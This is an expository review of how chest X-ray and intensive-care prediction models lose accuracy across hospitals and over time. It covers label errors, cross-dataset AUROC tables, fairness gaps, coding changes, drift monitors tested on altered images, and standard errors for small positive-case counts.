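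Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of the six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was 75–85% on "No Finding", 15–45% on pneumonia, 20–40% on pneumothorax, and 15–40% on lung cancer.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between doctors, since one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it in about a fifth of the images. But Rafferty and Rajan also checked the original reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the label of 70 images, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of them. In MIMIC-CXR, it did so in 61 of 71, though the paper's categories add up to 74. In most of the disputed cases, then, the original report was apparently right and the software had extracted the wrong label from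 it.

The rarity of some conditions can explain much of the gap between this result and the CheXpert labeller's high F1 scores. If 20 of 1,000 reports describe pneumonia and 400 rule it out, a labeller that finds all 20 cases but misreads 5% of the 400 adds 20 false ones, so half of its pneumonia labels are wrong. Counting uncertain mentions as positive would have a similar effect. Harmonisation probably also contributed to the poor result for lung cancer, since the software's original label was only "lesion".

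The audit shows that a positive label for pneumonia or pneumothorax is weak evidence of the disease. It does not show that half of all labels are wrong, because it gave rare conditions as much weight as "No Finding", which is far more common and more reliable.

### Seven architectures on four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan used seven neural-network architectures in their cross-dataset experiment. They first thinned out the common classes by one-sided selection, which discards majority-class examples that are redundant or close to the boundary between classes. This left between 14,180 images (CheXpert) and 35,892 images (MIMIC-CXR) per dataset. They then split each dataset by patient into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data.

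The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven models, averaged over the six labels, with AUPRC in brackets. Internal tests are in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.74–0.85 (0.32–0.59)** | 0.56–0.70 (0.17–0.36) | 0.48–0.61 (0.16–0.20) | 0.54–0.88 (0.17–0.71) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 (0.16–0.27) | **0.76–0.89 (0.36–0.70)** | 0.48–0.74 (0.15–0.30) | 0.49–0.86 (0.17–0.66) |
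| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 (0.16–0.19) | 0.51–0.69 (0.17–0.24) | **0.87–0.92 (0.58–0.77)** | 0.72–0.90 (0.25–0.74) |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 (0.18–0.21) | 0.48–0.68 (0.16–0.25) | 0.81–0.83 (0.51–0.57) | **0.92–0.94 (0.72–0.82)** |

The counts for the six labels add up to almost exactly the number of images, so the average prevalence is about one sixth and the chance level for AUPRC is about 0.17. Many of the external results are no better than chance.

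Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the architecture. That is true of some pairs, but the ranges for PadChest are very wide. Two closely related networks, ResNet50 and ResNet101, scored 0.83 and 0.82 when trained and tested on CheXpert. On PadChest, the same two models scored 0.59 and 0.88. A gap that large between such similar networks seems more likely to come from chance in training than from a property of Spanish X-rays.

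They also tested the models as a clinic would use them, with a fixed threshold for each condition. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the training hospital's validation data and left them unchanged elsewhere. The best internal F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across the four datasets, while external F1 was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. The models typically failed by flagging almost every patient. ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR, had a recall of 0.999 and a specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) of 0.001. Since "No Finding" is one of the six labels, this model gave nearly every patient that label along with all five disease labels.

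In a further experiment, a network correctly identified the source dataset for 90% of CheXpert images and practically all images from the other datasets, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It probably used clues such as printed text, scanner settings and image processing.

When researchers pool data from hospitals with different disease prevalence, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting the disease. In an equal mixture of CheXpert and PadChest, a model that could only tell the two datasets apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.74 for pneumothorax, because nearly all the cases come from CheXpert, the Stanford dataset. Recognising the hospital does no harm in a model trained on one dataset, because every image has the same hospital-specific features.

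### The conflict over MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

The strangest result in the table is for transfer from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert, where AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 even though both datasets are American and use the same labeller. Six years earlier, Pooch and colleagues had found that models trained on these two datasets transferred best.

Pooch and colleagues trained a single architecture, DenseNet-121, on each of the same four datasets. They used all frontal images, including about 250,000 from MIMIC-CXR and 191,000 from CheXpert, and reported results for eight findings. In a third comparison, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Regulating AI Adaptation*) trained models to detect pneumothorax at Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess and the NIH. For each hospital, they averaged the predictions of five models with different random seeds.

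| AUROC when moving | Pooch and colleagues, eight findings | Pooch and colleagues, pneumothorax | Wu and colleagues, pneumothorax | Rafferty and Rajan, six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.50–0.58 |
| CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.56–0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 to CheXpert | 0.682 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 0.48–0.54 |
| ChestX-ray14 to MIMIC-CXR | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.645 | 0.51–0.69 |
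| CheXpert to ChestX-ray14 | 0.793 | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.48–0.61 |
| MIMIC-CXR to ChestX-ray14 | 0.801 | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.48–0.74 |

The two teams that measured pneumothorax for the disputed move between Boston and Stanford got results within 0.01 of each other. A real collapse would have shown up in their results too.

Undersampling may account for part of the difference. Rafferty and Rajan had far less training data, and discarding borderline images makes an internal test easier than real practice. But most of their models scored above 0.85 on MIMIC-CXR, so they did learn something from it. A shortage of data also doesn't explain why their PadChest models scored 0.81 to 0.83 on ChestX-ray14, where Pooch and colleagues' model scored only 0.73.

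Restricting the images to PA views should, if anything, have raised the external scores, because it makes the hospitals more alike. The restriction could lower those scores if portable images give a model a clue to severe illness that holds in both places, but losing that clue should also have lowered the internal scores.

Rafferty and Rajan used one random seed for every run. That could explain the erratic results on PadChest, since a different seed might have reversed the ranking of the two ResNets. It is a poor explanation for results where all seven architectures did badly on the same move from one dataset to another.

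The remaining explanation, a fault in the pipeline, seems the most likely. The failures cluster around CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and flagging nearly every patient for every condition might result from the new images having pixel values on a different scale from the training images. Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The source classifier reportedly recognised almost every image from the other three datasets, yet its specificity of 0.973 for CheXpert means that it misattributed nearly 3% of those same images to CheXpert. This evidence doesn't prove a fault, and only a rerun could confirm or rule one out. For now, the finding that scores fall in external tests is well supported, but the size of the fall in this study is not.

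Pooch and colleagues recommend CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR for training because these seem the most representative of the four datasets. However, their CheXpert training set had 12,583 images with a pneumothorax, while their PadChest training set had 163. They acknowledge that models trained on PadChest may have transferred poorly because they had too few examples, and the same could be true of other rare findings.

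### Age, sex and race

Rafferty and Rajan broke down the internal results of one architecture by age and sex. AUROC was higher for men than for women in all three datasets they examined (0.85 and 0.80 in CheXpert, 0.93 and 0.90 in ChestX-ray14, and 0.96 and 0.91 in PadChest). Among age groups, AUROC was highest for patients aged 40 to 64 in all three datasets. In CheXpert, it was 0.88 for that group and 0.60 for patients under 40. In ChestX-ray14, the lowest AUROC was 0.61, for patients over 65.

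Rafferty and Rajan attribute these gaps to under-representation. This explanation fits ChestX-ray14, where only 12% of images come from patients over 65, but not the PadChest subset, where the model was less accurate for women and patients over 65 even though they made up 53% and 63% of it. Some of the groups are small, so chance may explain part of the gaps.

They left out MIMIC-CXR because it lacks age and sex. Yang and colleagues recovered both by linking its patients to their records in MIMIC-IV. They then trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR to test whether disease models use demographic traits as shortcuts. For each model, they checked how well the features it had learned for detecting disease predicted the patient's age, sex and race. The features predicted all three well.

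A model may encode such information without using it, so Yang and colleagues compared how strongly each model encoded a trait with how unequal its errors were between groups. The errors were false all-clears for "No Finding" and missed cases for diseases. Models that encoded age more strongly had larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for "No Finding". The largest gaps between the youngest and oldest adults were about 30 percentage points. The correlation does not prove that the models used age as a shortcut, but it is what one would expect if they did.

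Training methods that suppress demographic information closed much of the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUROC, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers tested the models on five other datasets. For five of the 16 combinations of condition and trait they examined, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, tended to be less fair elsewhere. In a separate example, a model trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared men and women at nearly the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

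AUROC carried over much better than fairness did, so an external test that reports only AUROC could miss that a model has become unfair on the new data. Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, which is further reason to doubt the near-chance results above.

### Moving a mortality model from Boston to Stanford

Hospitals differ in what they measure and how often, which is a problem for patient records but mostly not for X-rays. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, studied a well-known benchmark model that predicts death in hospital from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours of intensive care. Several dozen teams had used the benchmark to compare their methods. Röösli and colleagues reran the model on MIMIC-III, tested it on 6,407 stays at Stanford, then retrained it on Stanford data.

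| | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Stanford model at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Share of deaths flagged (recall) | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Share of patients who died | 11.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

AUROC fell by 0.034, close to the average fall of 0.037 that Rockenschaub and colleagues found across intensive-care studies. AUPRC fell more, and Stanford's slightly lower death rate explains only a little of that. The retrained model's AUROC of 0.872 shows that Stanford's patients were no harder to rank, so the loss came from moving the model to Stanford.

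The model also underestimated the risk of death by more at Stanford than in Boston. At Stanford it predicted an average risk of 7.0%, but 10.2% of patients died. In Boston it predicted 10.4%, and 11.6% died. A hospital could correct much of this error by adjusting the probabilities, but it would first have to know they were wrong.

The Boston stays in MIMIC-III differed from the Stanford stays in both their records and their patients. The average stay had a usable blood pressure reading for 43 of the 48 hours in MIMIC-III and 20 at Stanford. Height was missing from 81% of stays in MIMIC-III and 10% at Stanford. Asian patients accounted for 2% of stays in MIMIC-III and 14% at Stanford, and Hispanic patients for 3% and 16%. The MIMIC-III stays are from 2001 to 2012 and the Stanford stays are from 2014 to 2019, so the comparison mixes a change of period with the change of hospital.

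Predictions were worse for Black patients than for white patients at every stage, including after retraining. In Boston, predictions were also worse for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients. That gap disappeared when the team tested the model at Stanford and returned when they retrained it there. Röösli and colleagues note that both hospitals are affluent teaching hospitals, so moving the model to a small rural hospital could give quite different results.

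### Why "external" means different things

These moves all count as external tests, but they change different things. Moving from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert changes the hospital and how patients entered the dataset, but not the country, the language of the reports or the labeller. A good score on CheXpert therefore doesn't rule out that the model has learned the labeller's mistakes, because both datasets may contain them. Moving from ChestX-ray14 to PadChest changes the country, the language, the labelling method, the age of the patients and the prevalence of most conditions at once, so if the score falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Moving from MIMIC-IV to eICU replaces one teaching hospital with 208 hospitals of many kinds, but the data still come from American intensive care and from roughly the same years.

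The size of the drop in performance also depends on the comparison. Pooch and colleagues' model trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.834 on that dataset and 0.682 on CheXpert, a drop of 0.152. But CheXpert is a harder test, and even the model trained on it scored only 0.804 there, 0.122 more than the ChestX-ray14 model. This second comparison is usually the better guide to how much performance a hospital loses by importing a model instead of training its own.

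Losses also don't necessarily grow with distance. In the same experiment, the MIMIC-CXR model came within 0.01 of the local model in Spain but fell 0.04 short of the local model at Stanford. This may be partly because the Spanish model was trained on so few examples of some diseases that it was easy to match.

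## Change over time, real and simulated

A model can lose accuracy even at the hospital that trained it, because treatments, patients and record systems change. To measure this, researchers need to know when each patient came to the hospital. De-identification removes most of that information from the American datasets. Some studies therefore work with approximate years, while others create artificial changes and check whether a drift monitor raises an alarm.

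### What date shifting hides

MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a different random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn that two people admitted in "2130" were not necessarily admitted in the same real year. MIMIC-IV restores a little of the lost information by listing one shifted year for each patient, called the anchor year, and the real three-year period to which it belongs. There are five periods, from 2008–2010 to 2020–2022.

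MIT's online guide gives the example of a patient with an anchor year of 2153 and a period of 2008–2010, which means that 2153 stands for 2008, 2009 or 2010. An admission in 2154 therefore took place between 2009 and 2011, and one in 2160 between 2015 and 2017. The window is always three years wide because the anchor year is the only link to the real calendar.

The intervals between this patient's admissions are still exact, but nobody can tell whether the last one came before or after a new treatment guideline in mid-2016, or whether it fell in a flu season. For patients in the last period, researchers cannot distinguish an admission in spring 2020 from one in autumn 2022, though Covid-19 care changed greatly in between. They also cannot put different patients in order of arrival, so they cannot measure how many weeks a drift monitor takes to raise an alarm after a real change.

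Researchers who want yearly results have to estimate the year. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, use the midpoint of the three-year window, which can be a year off in either direction. This can make a sudden change look gradual. For example, if the hospital started giving every patient a blood test at the start of 2015, and admissions were equal each year, a third of the patients labelled 2014 would have had the test, as would two thirds of those labelled 2015 and all of those labelled 2016.

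The X-ray datasets differ in what they release.

| Dataset | Information about time | Can researchers put different patients in order? |
|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Year, month and day of each study | Yes |
| MIMIC-CXR | Shifted date, real time of day | Only roughly, by linking to MIMIC-IV |
| CheXpert | Order of each patient's studies, since 2024 | No |
| ChestX-ray14 | Follow-up number of each image | No |

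*MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2019) explains that the times of day in MIMIC-CXR are real, so researchers can still compare X-rays from day and night. The order of the CheXpert studies comes from an expanded release described in *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). That release also includes the radiologists' reports, with invented dates in place of the real ones, so a report may carry a plausible date unrelated to when the patient had the X-ray. *PadChest-GR* (2024) uses PadChest's dates to link each study to the patient's previous one. It excludes studies from the same day because the date alone does not show which came first.

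### Testing models year by year

Researchers usually split a dataset at random, so a model may train on patients from 2018 and then take its test on patients from 2012. No hospital could have done this in 2012. None of the 23 papers at the 2022 edition of CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, took time into account in its tests, according to Zhou and colleagues. They propose a procedure that imitates what a hospital could really have done:

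1. Choose a past year as the pretend launch date.
2. Train a model only on data up to and including that year.
3. Test it on held-back patients from the launch year and on all the patients from every later year.
4. Move the launch date forward by a year and repeat.

The study used six data sources: American cancer registries from 1975 to 2013, two Covid-19 datasets (analyzed by month instead of by year), the national waiting list for liver transplants, MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR. Models evaluated with a random split mostly scored higher than any model that a hospital could have had at the time.

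The largest swings were in the cancer data. AUROC for predicting five-year survival rose sharply around 1988, when the registries added detailed fields on the spread of the tumour. Several of the models lost much of that gain around 2003, when the registries dropped those fields, which the models had come to depend on. Models that had also trained on the years before 1988 performed better without these fields, probably because they had learned to predict survival from others.

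Which model scored best also depended on how the team tested it. In the random split, a neural network had the best scores for all three cancers. In the test over time, logistic regression overtook it once the models were 30 years old for breast cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 4 for lung cancer. Training on all the past data generally worked at least as well as training on only the last four years. The exception was the national Covid-19 dataset, where the disease and its patients were changing quickly and there was plenty of recent data.

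In MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, AUROC stayed roughly level. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outcomes may have been stable, or that the approximate dates may have smoothed out any changes. Their dates for MIMIC-CXR look imprecise, because they run from 2010 to 2018, while Johnson and colleagues collected the X-rays from 2011 to 2016. An error of one year in each direction would explain 2010 and 2017 but not 2018.

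In 2008 the Boston hospital changed its electronic record system, and Nestor and colleagues (2019) found that the AUROC of mortality models in MIMIC-III dropped suddenly at that point. They recovered much of the loss by training on the full history and grouping the raw measurements into clinical concepts. MIMIC-IV excludes the records from the old system, which makes it easier to use, but it can't be used to test how models handle this well-known change.

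### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

In 2015 American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose codes they use for billing. In *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) report that the number of diagnosis codes rose from 14,567 to 69,832 and the number of procedure codes from 3,878 to 71,920. Their paper wrongly dates the switch to 2012.

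Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, asked whether changes in the MIMIC-IV data coincide with changes in the performance of mortality models. They used 239,246 adult admissions from 2008 to 2019 and estimated the year of each admission. The patient died in 2.9% of admissions. The inputs included age, gender, ethnic group and ICD codes, which they merged into broad chapters common to both ICD revisions.

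They then analysed the data and the models separately. For the data, they compressed the records to three dimensions, measured how much each year's distribution differed from every other year's, and sorted the 12 years into two clusters. For the models, they trained one on each year's data, tested it on all 12 years, and clustered the years again by the resulting scores. Finally, they used Fisher's exact test to estimate how likely the two groupings were to agree this well by chance.

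The data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, but the recall of random forest models split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Models generally did best when the training year and the test year were on the same side of the ICD change. The team repeated the comparison for each combination of six performance measures, two model types and two clustering methods. The p-value was 0.02 or 0.03 in 23 of the 24 cases and 0.08 in the other.

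These p-values make the association look stronger than it is. In the recall example, the two groupings agree on 11 of the 12 years. Fisher's test assumes the years could have been grouped in any arrangement, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so each grouping in effect splits the sequence at one point. There are 11 possible points, and a random one would fall within a year of the split in the data 3 times in 11. The 24 tests are also not independent, since they all use the same 12 years. The p-values also do not measure how much accuracy the models lost.

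The link is still believable, mainly because the coding change gives it an obvious cause. Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated years may have exaggerated the break, but their main conclusions held when they used the original three-year periods. A bigger limitation is that hospital staff assign the billing codes after discharge, so nobody could run these models on a patient still in hospital, which makes the study better evidence about coding than about bedside prediction.

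### Changes in patients and changes in records

Fernández-Narro and colleagues report that some code chapters became more or less strongly linked to death, which is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. This can happen without any change in medicine. For example, a chapter for "other procedures" might cover 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 had minor procedures, and 9 died. The other 100 were on a heart-lung machine, and 50 died, so mortality in the chapter is 5.9%. If a new edition of the code book gives heart-lung machines their own chapter, mortality under "other procedures" falls to 1%, although no patient's risk has changed.

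Something similar probably happened in MIMIC-IV. "Other procedures" became rarer after the switch, while a chapter covering mechanical support outside the body became more common. The overall death rate, which doesn't depend on codes, stayed stable.

The experiment by Grundmann and colleagues shows that the people who prepare a dataset can also cause a shift. The team tested models trained on doctors' notes from the time of admission in MIMIC-III on newer intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. To compare the diagnoses, they translated ICD-10 codes back to ICD-9 with official conversion tables and kept only the first three digits. Some codes have no single equivalent, such as one for unspecified depression that can become either of two older codes. The team dropped notes with codes they could not translate automatically.

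| AUROC × 100 | Original MIMIC-III test notes | Matching patients in MIMIC-IV | Newer intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORe, diagnoses | 83.1 | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| CORe, death in hospital | 83.1 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| ProtoPatient, diagnoses | 86.1 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The middle column contains patients from the original test set, so new diseases or treatments cannot explain the drop. The MIMIC team had since changed its de-identification method, replacing names and dates with underscores instead of invented identifiers. About two thirds of ProtoPatient's total loss already appears in this column. Grundmann and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rely on very specific keywords in the old format. The comparison is imperfect because the middle column lacks patients from before 2008.

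The code change did little harm overall. ProtoPatient scored 77.1 on newer patients with ICD-9 diagnoses and 77.0 on those with translated ICD-10 diagnoses, though for procedures the scores were 89.6 and 85.9. Grundmann and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 study by Yang and colleagues (not the fairness study described earlier), who attributed a large drop in performance to the ICD switch and to changes in how staff took microbiology samples. Grundmann and colleagues suggest that written notes stay more consistent than other records. Their models also predicted the codes, whereas the models in the 2025 study used codes as inputs, which may also matter because a model has less usable information when its inputs change meaning.

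Most of the clearest breaks in these studies come from the records.

| Data | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, 2008 | Electronic record system | Records |
| Cancer registries, 1988 and 2003 | Fields on tumour spread | Records |
| MIMIC-IV, 2015 | Billing codes | Records |
| MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV | De-identification of notes | Records |
| National Covid-19 data, 2020–2022 | Ages of patients, waves of infection | Patients |

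Patients may change as much as record-keeping does, but more gradually. A change of software affects every record from a particular day, so it is easy to spot, while an ageing population shifts a little each year. A conversion table may repair a model after a code change, but not after a new drug has made an old risk score too pessimistic. Results about record-keeping also may not apply to other hospitals, which change their software at other times. To help distinguish the two kinds of change, researchers can check whether quantities that do not depend on the coding system, such as age or the death rate, changed at the same time.

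### How a staged shift works

Since real dates are hard to get, researchers often create a shift themselves. They take images that the model handles normally, change them in a known way, and check whether a drift monitor raises an alarm. A typical monitor compares each new batch with a reference set of ordinary cases. It can compare the images, a neural network's internal representations (the numbers it computes on the way to its answer), or the network's final outputs.

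One method is to mix in images from another dataset, for example by adding more and more PadChest images to a stream from CheXpert. If the stream switches completely, an alarm is almost guaranteed, since a network can recognise the source dataset of nearly every X-ray. Finding the smallest share of foreign images that sets off the alarm is more informative, but researchers still cannot tell from the alarm which of the many differences between the two datasets caused it.

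The other method is to alter the images with software, for example by blurring or brightening them. This changes one thing at a time and leaves the patients and their labels the same, so researchers can measure how much each change harms the model's performance.

### Alarms with and without harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used the second method to find out whether an alarm means that a model has got worse. They used images from ChestX-ray14 to test two public models of the same architecture, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They looked at five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung.

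The team altered 2,000 test images in 30 ways, using ten kinds of alteration at three strengths each. These included noise, rotation, lower resolution and a covered patch in the centre. For each of the 30, the monitor compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. It computed a distance between the two groups, then shuffled all 400 images 999 times and recomputed the distance each time. It raised an alarm if fewer than 5% of the recomputed distances were at least as large as the original.

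Two models and 30 alterations gave 60 cases. Monitoring the internal representation raised an alarm in 97% of them, and monitoring the raw outputs did so in 52%. When the team compared unaltered test images with the reference set, the two monitors gave false alarms in 3 and 4 of 60 trials, about what a 5% threshold should produce.

It would be easy to conclude that the first monitor is better. To test this, the team built changes that could not affect the model's answers. The last step of these networks multiplies the internal numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. If an output is the sum of two internal numbers, 3 and 5, then changing them to 4 and 4 leaves it at 8. In general, the last step is

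*z* = *Wh* + *b*

where *h* is the list of 1,024 internal numbers, *W* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and *z* is the list of outputs. Adding any change *δ* for which *Wδ* = 0 has no effect on *z*. The team took the direction in which the internal numbers varied most and removed the part of it that would have affected the outputs:

*v*<sub>null</sub> = *v* − *W*<sup>T</sup>(*WW*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>+</sup>*Wv*

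*v* is the original direction, T swaps the rows and columns of the matrix, and + marks a generalised inverse. They moved all the internal numbers along *v*<sub>null</sub> by three different amounts in each model. Each model's 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. The representation monitor measured these harmless changes as similar in size to many of the real image alterations.

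The alarms correctly detected changes in the model's internal numbers, but they did not show whether the model had got worse. This also helps explain the gap between 97% and 52%. For a typical image alteration, about 87% of the internal change, measured by squared size, was in directions that did not affect the five outputs.

Badea and colleagues next tested which signals could predict harm. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. They fitted a simple rule on nine kinds of alteration in one model, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other model. The average change in predicted probability worked best, with a typical error of 0.007. Always guessing the average harm from the nine kinds gave an error of 0.015, and neither signal from the internal representation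 did better.

The order reversed for AUROC. A signal from the internal representation had the lowest error, and the change in predicted probability did worse than guessing the average. If every patient's predicted risk rises by the same amount, the probabilities become wrong but the ranking stays the same, so a signal that tracks one kind of harm can miss the other. A hospital would have to decide which harm it cares about before choosing a monitor.

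Neither model met the study's accuracy threshold, an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on the ChestX-ray14 images. The CheXpert model scored 0.733 and the MIMIC-CXR model 0.714. The protocol did not specify what to do if both failed. The team kept both models, disclosed the decision and made no claims about clinical use. The result for the harmless changes follows from algebra and does not depend on the models' accuracy, but the findings on predicting harm might differ with more accurate models.

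A follow-up with two other networks gave similar results. These networks, whose final layers were trained on ChestX-ray14 images, scored 0.765 and 0.772. Representation monitoring raised an alarm in 57 of 60 cases and output monitoring in 36, and again only the representation monitor responded to the six harmless changes. The team designed the follow-up after the main analysis and used the same test images, so it checks whether the results depend on the choice of network but is not an independent replication.

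### Comparison with real hospital data

Monitoring studies on real hospital data also suggest that data can change without harming a model's performance. Badea and colleagues cite work by Kore and colleagues on a large series of chest X-rays from routine care, in which monitors could detect a change in the data while the model's overall performance held steady. This agreement makes it less likely that the staged result comes only from artificial blur and noise. The alarm rate in a hospital could still differ from 97% or 52%, because those figures depend on which 30 alterations the team chose.

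A staged shift is good for testing whether a monitor works at all, because the researcher knows when the change began, how large it was and what it did to the model, and can repeat the test with an untouched copy of the same images. A monitor that misses a severe staged change is unlikely to be much use for a similar real one. But altering an image does not change the patient's diagnosis or how a radiologist words a report, so the test cannot show how a monitor would respond to a new treatment or labelling rule. Some failures also do not show up in the images. Badea and colleagues point to experience with 17 deployed radiology algorithms, where problems also came from how the hospital routed images and how staff used the software.

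False alarms are also hard to estimate from staged tests. A monitor with a 5% threshold that runs once a week will raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. In practice it would probably raise more, because the mix of patients varies with holidays and flu seasons, whereas the unaltered images in a staged test come from a fixed pool in random order.

Of the four X-ray datasets, only PadChest has the dates needed to run a monitor on several years of real images in order. A fall in measured accuracy would still be hard to interpret, because all the labels from the earlier years come from a neural network. According to Bustos and colleagues, physicians hand-labelled only reports from 2014 to 2017.

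## Sample size and the number of positive cases

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on the number of positive cases, which can be small even in a very large dataset if the condition is rare. PadChest contains about 160,000 images, but a test for pneumothorax on it may include only five positive images. Research on distribution shift largely compares test scores, so readers need to know how much each score could have varied by chance.

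### From 160,000 images to five cases

The filtered PadChest data that Rafferty and Rajan used contain 20,817 images, of which 48 show a pneumothorax. A random tenth of the data went into the test set, which would be expected to include about five of those 48 images, though the number could easily have been two or eight.

The filtering removed many cases, but pneumothorax is rare in PadChest even without it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) kept all frontal views, including those of patients lying down, and its training set still has only 248 pneumothorax images out of 69,122 (0.4%).

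### The standard error of AUROC

The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on one test set and the score it would get on an unlimited number of similar patients. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for AUROC that needs only the score and the number of cases:

SE = √{ [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*<sub>+</sub> − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> − *A*²) + (*n*<sub>−</sub> − 1)(*Q*<sub>2</sub> − *A*²)] / (*n*<sub>+</sub>*n*<sub>−</sub>) }

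*Q*<sub>1</sub> = *A* / (2 − *A*) and *Q*<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

*A* is the AUROC, and *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of positive and negative cases. *Q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that two random positive cases both rank above a random negative one. *Q*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that one random positive case ranks above two random negative ones. The short expressions for *Q*<sub>1</sub> and *Q*<sub>2</sub> assume a particular distribution of the model's scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible distributions gave almost the same standard error.

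At an AUROC of 0.90, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.818, *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 0.853 and *A*² is 0.81. With 5 positive and 2,077 negative cases, as in PadChest, the result is

SE = √[(0.09 + 4 × 0.0082 + 2,076 × 0.0426) / (5 × 2,077)] = 0.092

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's true AUROC. The table applies the formula to all four filtered datasets.

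| Pneumothorax, at AUROC 0.90 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images after filtering | 14,180 | 35,892 | 31,419 | 20,817 |
| Positive cases | 1,462 | 1,867 | 1,556 | 48 |
| Prevalence | 10.3% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 0.23% |
| Positive cases in a 10% test set | 146 | 187 | 156 | 5 |
| Standard error | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.092 |
| 95% interval | ±0.03 | ±0.03 | ±0.03 | ±0.18 |

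CheXpert has fewer images than PadChest but gives a far more precise test. When negative cases greatly outnumber positive ones, the last term in the formula dominates and the standard error is close to √(0.0426/*n*<sub>+</sub>). Adding a million patients without a pneumothorax to the PadChest test would leave the standard error at 0.092. An interval of ±0.05 needs about 66 positive cases, or roughly 29,000 images at PadChest's filtered prevalence.

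Every PadChest image is new to a model trained elsewhere, so all 48 cases could be included in the external test, which would narrow the interval to ±0.06. Rafferty and Rajan used only the 10% test sets for their external tests, which simplifies the comparison with the internal score but excludes most of the rare cases.

The same limit applies to recall, also called sensitivity. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* shows that the standard error of recall depends on the number of actual positives. At a sensitivity of 0.80, the standard error is 0.18 with five positive cases and 0.03 with 187. The PadChest test has about 2,000 negative cases, so it can measure the rate of false alarms very precisely, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how many collapsed lungs the model misses.

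### Where the normal approximation fails

The PadChest interval runs from 0.72 to 1.08, although AUROC cannot exceed 1. The calculation assumes symmetric errors, but a score of 0.90 can fall much further than it can rise.

Hanley and McNeil offer a rule of thumb for when this matters. They work out how many independent pairs, each of one positive and one negative case, would measure AUROC equally well:

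*m* = *A*(1 − *A*) / SE²

The approximation becomes poor when the expected number of misranked pairs, *m*(1 − *A*), falls below 5. The PadChest test has 10,385 pairs, but they all share five positive cases, so they carry only about as much information as 11 independent pairs, of which about one would be misranked. The MIMIC-CXR test is equivalent to about 390 independent pairs, of which 39 would be misranked, so ±0.03 is a reasonable interval for that test.

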